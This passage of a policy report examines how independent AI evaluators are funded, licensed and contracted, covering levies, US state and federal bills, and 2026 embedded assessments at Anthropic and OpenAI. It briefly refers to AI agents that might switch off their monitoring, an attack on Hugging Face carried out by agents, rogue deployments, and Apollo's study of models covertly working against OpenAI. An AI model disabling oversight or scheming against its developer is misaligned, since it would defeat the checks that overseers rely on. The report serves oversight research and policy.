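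Koivula and Tlaie also propose moving evaluators to a different company after a set period. This limits how attached they become to one developer, but each move wastes what they have learned about that developer's systems. With only a few qualified evaluators, each developer would soon get the same ones back.

Finally, the licensing body would review a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew a credible complaint. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and would get no new assignments after serious or repeated failures. The fund would keep a reserve to pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto. The Gujarat trial suggests that such repeat measurements matter a good deal.

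The reviewers would need the same rare skills as the people they review. If they come from the same small circle, they may share its blind spots and approve a test that missed something important. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the bodies in their design either don't exist yet or have no mandate to do this work.

Even under a well-run fund, evaluators share an interest in keeping the levy. An evaluator that no longer worries about pleasing one developer might still hesitate to publish a finding that made the whole testing system look useless.

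### Institutions that already do part of this

Kalkar and colleagues draw on five institutions, none of which combines compulsory payment, independent assignment and outside checks in the way they propose.

| Institution | Who pays | Protection it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit oversight board (PCAOB) | Listed companies and broker-dealers, by law | Companies can't refuse to pay | Companies still hire their own auditors |
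| Skilled-person reviews by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The firm under review | The regulator can appoint the reviewer | The regulator may let the firm appoint one instead |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and the motor industry | Separate committees oversee and review the research | Both sponsors must keep paying |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Meta can't simply dismiss a member | Meta decides whether to add more money |
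| International Accord | Clothing brands | Brands share the cost on a sliding scale | Brands can decline to sign |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of company auditors. Its funding is secure because it comes from a compulsory fee and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public regulator, oversees its budget. The fee pays for these inspections, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting money and reviewing quality, but not for taking the choice of evaluator away from the company.

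The FCA's reviews show that a regulator can separate paying from choosing without a pooled fund. When the FCA wants an independent expert to examine a bank or another regulated firm, it can appoint the expert and bill the firm. An AI regulator could use the same power after an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face. The developer would pay but could not choose the investigators or decide how long they stayed. The law would have to define when the regulator may order a review. A power used only after something goes wrong also does little for testing before release.

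Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. The trust initially received $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and a separate set of trustees must agree before any contract ends early. This protects a member who has just made an unpopular decision, but Meta still decides whether to add money to the trust, as it did in 2026. A developer could copy this arrangement without any new law. It would give an evaluator several years of secure funding, after which the evaluator would have to ask the developer for more.

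The Health Effects Institute studies how air pollution harms people. Its two sponsors, the Environmental Protection Agency and the vehicle industry, have different interests in the results. An AI fund with both public and industry money might gain some of the same balance, though less if the government was also eager to promote its AI companies.

Clothing brands pay for the International Accord, which deals with safety in the garment factories that supply them. The equivalent in AI would be to charge the banks, hospitals and software companies that buy access to models. These buyers have more reason than the developer to want an accurate report, because they will suffer if the model fails. Kalkar and colleagues want such companies to contribute as testing spreads to the products they use.

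AI already has a small voluntary pool, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which takes money from developers and philanthropists. The Meridian Institute ran it independently at first, and Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Forum to expand it into the larger fund they proposed. The AI Safety Fund shows that rival developers can pool their money. But it awards research grants and doesn't assign an evaluator to each new model, and developers can stay out. If five developers agree to pay $20 million each and one then refuses, the other four must pay $25 million each or accept a fund that is a fifth smaller.

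### How much a levy could raise

In August 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $65 billion, and The Business Times reported that OpenAI's was about $40 billion. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, and neither figure is audited. A 0.1% levy on the combined $105 billion would raise about $105 million a year.

| For comparison | Yearly amount | How the levy compares |
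|---|---|---|
| US centre, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million, including the loan | 7 times as much |
| US centre, requested for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Nearly 4 times |
| UK AISI | £66 million (about $86 million) | 1.2 times |
| METR, if it had 50 staff at the cost assumed earlier | About $19 million | 5.5 times |
| AI Safety Fund, one group of grants | A little over $5 million | About 20 times |
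| Anthropic's expected investment with Accenture | At least $200 million | About half |

So a levy of 0.1% on two companies' revenue could fund an institute larger than UK AISI. Finding the staff would be harder than finding the money. Kalkar and colleagues divide their fund between evaluations, a reserve for repeat tests, shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration, but they don't suggest percentages. If 60% went to evaluations, $63 million would buy 70 engagements at the $900,000 each assumed earlier. Each engagement takes six people four months, or two person-years, so the fund would need 140 full-time evaluators, whereas METR has fewer than 50 staff in total.

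A new fund of this size would probably have to spend much of its money on training in its first few years. It could also pay for human comparison runs. A reserve of 15% would cover about 17 repeat engagements, or one for every four originals.

A fixed percentage doesn't have to be negotiated every year, but the fund would double if revenue doubled, even if developers released no more models than before. The alternative is to set a budget first and divide it among the developers in proportion to their revenue. On these figures Anthropic would pay 62% and OpenAI 38%, so a pool with only these two members would depend heavily on each of them. It would need more members and a legal duty to pay before its funding was safe from one unhappy company.

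METR would have to decide whether money from a compulsory fund counts as money from AI companies, which it refuses.

### What the law requires now

None of the current laws or proposals in the table below has developers pay into a pool that funds an evaluator chosen by someone else.

| Measure | Status | Who chooses and pays | Rule on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; state must set its rules by 2028 | The company may hire and pay an IVO, but needn't | Pay can't depend on the result; no operational or management dependence |
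| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; register due by 2029 | Creates no separate payer | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits from 2028 | The developer hires and may pay | No financial interest in either direction; pay can't depend on the result |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026; voluntary pilot | The company, from up to five approved IVOs | The state approves the IVOs |
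| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign it | The developer arranges the evaluator | Evaluator must be independent, external and qualified |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026, since split up | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Federal licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026; in committee in September | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Federal licence and conflict-of-interest rules |
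| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | The developer | No legally enforceable rule |

#### California

California's SB 813 allows an IVO to take money from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates" but bans any payment that depends on the result, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The ban removes the most direct incentive to favor the company, but the IVO still has an incentive to get its contract renewed. An IVO must also tell the state each year about funding changes that affect its independence, which could help outsiders notice when it starts to depend heavily on one client.

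An earlier version of the bill would have given companies more reason to seek a lenient certificate. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that if an approved private body had certified a developer's model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Legislators also dropped a proposed state commission on AI standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed that change but still thought it premature for California to have its own framework for IVOs.

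From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out a covered AI audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version of the bill banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit, but the final version appears to let an auditor accept an offer the day after finishing.

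The rule on conflicts is broader, covering any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. That could well include Accenture's work installing Claude. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the law's independence rules because their profession already regulates them.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cited a state estimate that an earlier version of the registration scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Registration fees will help pay to run the scheme but won't fund audits.

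#### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to have an outside audit every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, but doesn't test what the model can do. A company could therefore pass the audit with a very dangerous model if it had followed its published procedures.

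The Illinois legislation bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The rule clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a consulting business like Accenture's. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty is about the price of the six-person engagement in the earlier example, so developers may comply more out of concern for their reputation than to avoid the fine.

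Illinois also has a small levy. From 2027, each large developer must pay its share of the state's cost of administering the law. None of this money goes to the auditors. A legislature that wanted a pooled fund could build on this levy by adding the cost of the audits to it and having the state agency assign the auditors.

Connecticut's pilot covers AI systems more generally and is voluntary. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs to assess systems against risk standards that the state sets. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if somebody sues it. This gives companies a reason to take part and to prefer the IVO most likely to pass them.

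#### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that developers that sign the code must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Koivula and Tlaie note that the code requires this only in certain circumstances. The rule guarantees some outside testing but leaves the developer to find the evaluator. A signatory that picks a weak one runs a risk that a developer in Illinois doesn't, because the AI Office can appoint its own experts under the AI Act if it doubts the results.

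#### Proposals in Washington

In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would require audits twice a year by IVOs that the US centre had certified. Developers would hire those IVOs themselves, according to DLA Piper (2026).

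The sponsors later split up the draft, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary newsletter, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years would need a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer follows its safety framework and also whether the framework is good enough, which is a harder question than the one assessors must answer in Illinois. A shortage of IVOs could delay new models as effectively as a ban, according to the newsletter. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, study the market for assessors every year.

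The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in that month's elections. If the bill hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January, it must start again. Trahan is a Democrat, so it could return with a sponsor in the majority. The bill would override some state laws, according to Amuse on X, and could replace the Illinois audit before the first one takes place.

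The voluntary White House accord commits companies to less than any of these laws does. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which developers choose and pay for their own evaluators, and fear it will devalue the idea of an IVO.

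### Competing for the developer's custom

Under the independent verification organization (IVO) model, the government sets the goal and licenses several private verifiers, which compete to find better ways of checking whether developers meet it. Supporters think this competition is an advantage because officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and a test written into law soon goes out of date.

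*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the AI law institute LawAI, objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. Verifiers would then compete to please developers, and a strict one could lose business to a more lenient rival with the same licence. The essay wrongly says that SB 813 failed; California enacted it without the protection from lawsuits. But the objection also applies to the final law, because developers can still choose their verifier.

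The main reply comes from Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted the IVO model across the United States. It argues that the FRONTIER Act would hold developers and verifiers to one public standard, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. A verifier would therefore risk losing much more than one contract.

Whether the threat of losing a licence keeps evaluators honest depends on the chance of detection. In the earlier example of the renewal model, an honest but unfavourable report reduced an evaluator's expected income by $0.8 million. If losing its licence would cost the evaluator $10 million and a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the expected penalty is only $0.5 million, so the evaluator still earns more by being lenient. At a 20% chance, the expected penalty rises to $2 million, which is more than the evaluator loses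 by being honest. Licences can therefore work, but only if the government repeats some of the tests or audits evaluators closely, rather than waiting for a catastrophe to reveal which verifier was careless. The June draft would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would have faced little legal risk.

Having an administrator assign the evaluators addresses LawAI's objection more directly. Verifiers could still compete, but a committee would rank their plans on quality before looking at price. The drawback is that this requires another public institution, which could be slow or come under political pressure.

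#### Requiring insurance instead

LawAI would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger of a model has to pay from its own capital when the model causes damage, so it has a reason to demand honest testing and to charge careless developers more. The evaluator's client would be a company that loses money if the report is wrong, which is better than a client that wants to launch the model.

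This works less well for the largest risks, because an insurer pays for losses only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and the policy covers $500 million. The insurer's expected loss is $500,000 a year, while the total expected damage is $10 million. If a $900,000 evaluation led to changes that halved the risk, it would save the public $5 million a year but the insurer only $250,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for it.

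Koivula and Tlaie also like the idea of cheaper insurance for developers that undergo credible testing, but they warn that AI risks may be global and affect many parties at once. An insurer can spread the risk of factory fires because few factories burn down at the same time, but a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims in a day. They add that insurance needs clear liability laws, since an insurer has no liability to price if nobody can hold the developer responsible.

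Insurers also compete for developers' business. An insurer that asked for less testing could offer a cheaper policy for years before a large claim exposed its mistake, and the managers who sold the policy might have left by then. Still, the insurer would be risking its own money, unlike an IVO on a fixed fee.

Insurance and a pooled fund could work together. The fund would pay for tests of rare and very large dangers that no insurer has enough reason to investigate, and insurers would use the results to set their premiums. Kalkar and colleagues list insurers among the users of an IVO's findings. An insurer that had to pay for ordinary accidents would also have a reason to complain to the licensing body about an evaluator whose reports repeatedly understated the risks.

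## Agreeing access, publication and conflict-of-interest rules

Until a law or a pooled fund sets the rules, an evaluator's agreement with a developer determines what the evaluator can see and publish. The two sides should agree the terms before work starts, because a developer that has seen a damaging finding has a reason to dispute them.

The terms matter most in an embedded assessment, where evaluators encounter trade secrets. Three documents suggest what to ask for. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1, a general standard, for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. More than 200 researchers have now signed the Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research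 centre GovAI, is the most detailed.

### Scope, access and time

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building an assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. A developer might claim, for example, that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to switch the monitoring off. The evaluator can use such a claim to decide which records to request, and readers can later see which claims the evaluator couldn't check. But the developer will probably choose claims it can defend, so the evaluator needs the right to add others.

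*Embedded Assessments* recommends treating evaluators like the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They would test systems directly, question staff and read internal documents. The developer would grant further requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to give the evaluator. This default helps because an evaluator can't list everything it needs before it knows which records exist. The evaluator would also have a list of refusals, which it should have the right to publish.

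Developers want protection in return, such as company-issued laptops, escorts, activity logs and a ban on taking copies away. *Embedded Assessments* accepts most of these measures but warns that too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. If the developer held the only copy of the notes, it could end the evaluators' access and leave them with nothing to check their report against. A neutral third party could hold a sealed copy.

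METR already restricts what its staff can see and say. It gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone present knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's output. When staff comment on a developer, they can use only public information. These rules should reduce developers' fear of leaks, but they mean the public learns of an alarming discovery only if the agreement lets METR publish it.

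A fixed period of access is the easiest to plan, but an evaluator that notices something odd on the last day must drop it or negotiate more time. The two sides could instead agree to continue until the evaluator has completed certain tests, up to a maximum. *Embedded Assessments* argues for a continuous presence, like the two or more resident inspectors at each US nuclear plant. Placing two people at each of five developers would occupy ten experienced evaluators all year, not counting anyone who checks their work from outside.

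Adan and colleagues want access programmes to last several years, with written renewal terms. For an evaluator that fears losing access, those terms may matter as much as what it can see in the first year.

### Money and personal ties

The open letter rules out any reward that depends on the findings. It also says that frontier developers shouldn't own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it. Accenture would struggle to meet this condition at Anthropic.

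Evaluators can still charge a fee under these rules. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped to develop AEF-1, asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no money for others. It states in every public report which arrangement applied.

Apollo has the simplest rule on shares, which bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from taking part in its evaluation. *Embedded Assessments* argues that expertise is too scarce to exclude everyone with a past connection to a developer. It suggests disclosing conflicts, rotating evaluators and restricting their next jobs. Some senior US bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined.

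Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 standard leaves large gaps. In his hypothetical example, a man gives his sister his shares in the AI company they founded together, then starts an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also objects that the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

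People sometimes move between AI developers, funders and evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of METR's funders. This history isn't evidence of bad judgement, but a conflict-of-interest check limited to current employment would miss it.

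The parties can close some of these gaps in their agreement without waiting for a new standard. The agreement could extend recusal to staff whose close relatives hold shares in the developer, require staff to declare jobs and consulting from the past two years, and bar them from discussing future jobs with the developer until some months after the report is published. A small team may not be able to spare everyone with a minor conflict, so a former employee of the developer could explain how its training system works while a colleague with no such tie writes the conclusions.

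### Redaction and withdrawal

Developers have good reasons to remove some material, such as details of an unfixed security flaw. Dario Amodei has proposed letting them redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not merely unfavourable findings. "Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of these categories, since news of almost any serious safety failure could hurt a company that wants to sell shares to the public. An evaluator could ask to limit that category to information that would help a competitor build or improve a model.

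The developer and the evaluator will still disagree about particular passages. A detail of how the developer trained its model might be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is unsafe. The agreement could name someone to decide such disputes and set a deadline, after which the evaluator may publish.

Evaluators also need the right to disclose redactions and say whether they affect the report's conclusions. If they have this right and a report mentions no redactions, readers can reasonably assume nothing important is missing. Without it, readers may be unable to tell a complete report from one that has lost its worst finding. Evaluators can disclose a redaction without revealing a trade secret, for example by writing "OpenAI removed evidence that bears on our second conclusion."

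An exit clause is more drastic. The version in *Embedded Assessments* lets the developer block the findings, but the public still learns the assessment's purpose and dates. Such a clause may persuade a nervous company to take part. Readers are much worse off with a silent exit, in which the developer leaves and nobody may mention that it took part.

Suppose eight developers join a study, three of them have a serious weakness, and two of those three withdraw. If the withdrawals aren't announced, readers see a serious weakness at one developer in six (17%), when the true figure is three in eight (38%). If the evaluator can announce that two developers left, readers at least know that the true figure is between one and three in eight.

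The evaluator should be able to withdraw too, and to explain why. Otherwise its name could lend credibility to an assessment it considered hopeless.

### Escalation and protection for staff

An evaluator that discovers an urgent danger can't wait until its next report to raise it. *Embedded Assessments* recommends telling a named senior employee responsible for safety, and then the board or another oversight body if the company doesn't deal with the problem. In exceptional cases the evaluator could go to a government body, although the paper expects this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. Each step needs a deadline, because otherwise a developer could prevent escalation by continuing to discuss the warning.

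The evaluator's staff also need legal protection. In a safe harbour clause, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The agreement should also preserve any right to report wrongdoing to the authorities. *Embedded Assessments* calls for protecting individual evaluators from their own employer as well as the developer. This is sensible because an organisation that fears losing access might punish an employee who puts that access at risk.

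The developer's employees are at least as exposed. They often know about undocumented problems, but their employer can dismiss them for revealing too much. A clause for them could list the topics and channels they may use, and rule out discipline for anyone who answers a question within those limits.

### The first embedded assessments

The first engagements fell well short of these terms, though some were meant only as pilots. METR doesn't charge developers for risk assessments, so it paid its own staff for all the work in this table, and developers supplied access and model use.

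| Engagement in 2026 | People and time | What evaluators could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor internal AI agents | A public report with sensitive details removed |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Four developers took part | Answers to a detailed questionnaire and other private information | A report that needed no company's approval |
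| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, 21 July to 11 August | Two people, about three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, July and August | Three people, six days | Records of what the agents did, but not the model itself | A detailed report that described the significance of redactions |

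The March pilot shows that a weak agreement can still produce a good result when the developer cooperates. Anthropic fixed one serious fault less than 24 hours after METR identified it. But according to *Embedded Assessments*, METR's public report describes no formal process for escalating a problem that Anthropic declined to fix, and the two sides had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

The Frontier Risk Report, published in May, contained METR's conclusion about rogue deployments. The four participating developers gave METR private information and an unusually strong right to publish without their approval. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell exactly where the published evidence is less complete than the original. An undisclosed withdrawal would do the most harm in a joint study like this, because readers need to know whether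 any other company started and then left.

The monitoring review at OpenAI had the weakest publication terms. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions, as Reuters reported in October. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent. They had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. A right to return and repeat the relevant tests would have let them do so, and the retesting might have taken only a few days.

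The Hugging Face investigation, which grew from two days to six, shows the value of being able to extend the work. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after the original two days, they would have had to draw conclusions from records they knew were incomplete.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR and Redwood said they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. Emphasis and tone can matter a good deal because many readers of a long report remember only the summary and the strongest sentences.

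### The October dispute over editorial control

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

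Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. This puts the most pressure to please Anthropic on new firms, which have no reputation to rely on. If the approval requirement is meant to be temporary, the agreement should specify when it ends, for instance after the first report.

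OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Its summer monitoring review hadn't followed that practice, which is a good reason to put evaluators' right to disclose major redactions in writing.

The companies worried most that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second restriction is reasonable for an individual, but it would quickly use up scarce staff. Separate teams of six at five developers would need 30 people, well over half of METR's staff.

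Letting a company escort watch interviews is harder to justify. An engineer is unlikely to criticise the company's safeguards in front of a colleague who may report the conversation, so the escort could supervise computer access but stay out of interviews.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the arrangement with METR under which six researchers have access comparable to an employee's. METR takes no fee, and Amodei had promised evaluators "ongoing access", so the work has no end date. If Anthropic's account of its terms for established evaluators is accurate, METR also decides what to conclude and publish, though sensitive information may be redacted. These are the best terms of any engagement covered here, although Anthropic generally keeps the design of its models from the team. It is too early to know how the terms will work if METR finds something Anthropic badly wants to keep private.

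### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

According to CNBC, OpenAI said it had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and a third employee that month for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but Balesni and Korbak believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi.

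Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties. He worried that this fear would let the company cut corners on safety. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

An outsider can't settle this without knowing what the three shared and which rules applied. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and working with an evaluator doesn't entitle employees to share whatever they like. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff from sharing information with evaluators. Employees who don't know what they may share will probably share much less than the rules allow, and an evaluator may never learn which questions went unanswered for that reason.

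A list of permitted topics and channels would help both sides. It would have let OpenAI point to the rule the three had broken, if they had broken one, and given them a defence if they hadn't. An independent person could also review any dismissal connected with an assessment and tell the evaluator whether the employee had stayed within the rules, without revealing the secret involved.

### OpenAI's four agreements in November

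On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Evaluator | Subject and length | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI; six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems and some researchers | Two reports, with limits on what staff told it |
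| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, training and test records from that run | Terms less clear than Apollo's |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, the tests, their results and some researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Signals inside models | General lessons, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

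OpenAI is probably paying Apollo, which normally charges fair market value, while METR takes no fees. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work closely resembles a contract to help OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a service mainly for the developer does little to inform the public.

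Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, a right that METR and Redwood lacked in the summer monitoring review.

The agreement gives Apollo less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Apollo can publish information from staff discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds logs that confirm it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI the most control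 over whether Apollo can publish problems that left no record.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed, and a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement. Transluce's six weeks of work may lead to another eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

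thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't meet Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also consider the terms a retreat from that promise. Balesni recalled seeing outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

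OpenAI responds that its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the field hasn't yet agreed on norms for such work. That is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it doesn't explain the choice of subjects, since checking whether a company kept its promises often requires less sensitive material than studying its largest training run.

### Does refusing a fee make an evaluator freer?

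The desire for future access can influence evaluators even when they are not paid. METR took no fee for its work on the Hugging Face report, but METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stood by the report's findings, and their concern was partly public-spirited, because they wanted other companies to allow similar investigations.

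Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't address the pressure that the prospect of future access puts on evaluators, and he is right that no disclosure form will remove it. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

An evaluator that takes no fee, but whose access the developer can end at any time, risks losing that access with every yearly report. Another evaluator might have a paid three-year agreement that gives it the right to publish and to disclose redactions, and that the developer can't cancel because of a finding. That evaluator is safe until its third report, when the agreement is due for renewal and it could lose both its access and its income.

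An unpaid evaluator can turn down an agreement without having to cut jobs, but this protects its findings only if it is willing to refuse. In the summer, METR and Redwood accepted a ban on disclosing redactions, although METR would have lost no fee by refusing. They may have been right that a pilot on poor terms was better than none.

Contractual rights can also be hard to enforce. A small evaluator is unlikely to sue OpenAI over a redaction, particularly if it hopes to test the company's models again. The most useful rights take effect without a lawsuit, such as permission to publish after 30 days unless the developer has identified specific passages to remove.

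For any single report, firm contractual rights probably protect a finding better than working without a fee. Over many years the fee matters more, because even a good agreement expires and the developer decides whom to hire next. An evaluator with firm rights, no fee and enough other work to survive losing its access would be more independent than either evaluator in the comparison. METR's placement at Anthropic comes closest to this, but Anthropic still controls whether it continues.

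Apollo and METR are both working inside OpenAI, Apollo probably for pay and METR without it, so comparing them may partly show whether payment affects an evaluator's independence. They are studying different subjects, so a harsher report from one wouldn't show that payment made the difference. Comparing what each asked for and didn't get, and how much of its evidence OpenAI removed, would be more informative.

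## Judging a published evaluation by its funding and terms

Few readers ever see the agreement between an evaluator and a developer. They see a report, or a developer's paragraph about one, and have to work out the terms for themselves. Seven questions help, in roughly the order in which an evaluation happens:

1. Who chose the evaluator? If the developer did, it may have passed over a stricter one.
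2. Who paid, in money and in kind? A useful answer names the payer and covers free use of models.
3. What access did the evaluator have, and for how long? Look for the model version, the state of its safeguards and the dates.
4. Who could edit or block the report? Correcting errors is harmless, but approving conclusions is not.
5. What did the evaluator leave untested?
6. Who on the team had a conflict of interest, and what did the evaluator do about it?
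7. Could anyone else repeat the work?

A missing answer shouldn't count as a good one, though it doesn't prove that anything improper happened. A reader short of time should first check who could block the report and whether anyone has repeated the test. A biased evaluator is much more likely to be exposed if other people can repeat the test.

### Who tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and on what terms

Several bodies with different sources of money tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes OpenAI's own tests and summarises work by METR, UK AISI, SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research. METR published its own report in June. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers biology, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming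 research*, a page listing its assessments, has one sentence of findings on Sol. (Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend.)

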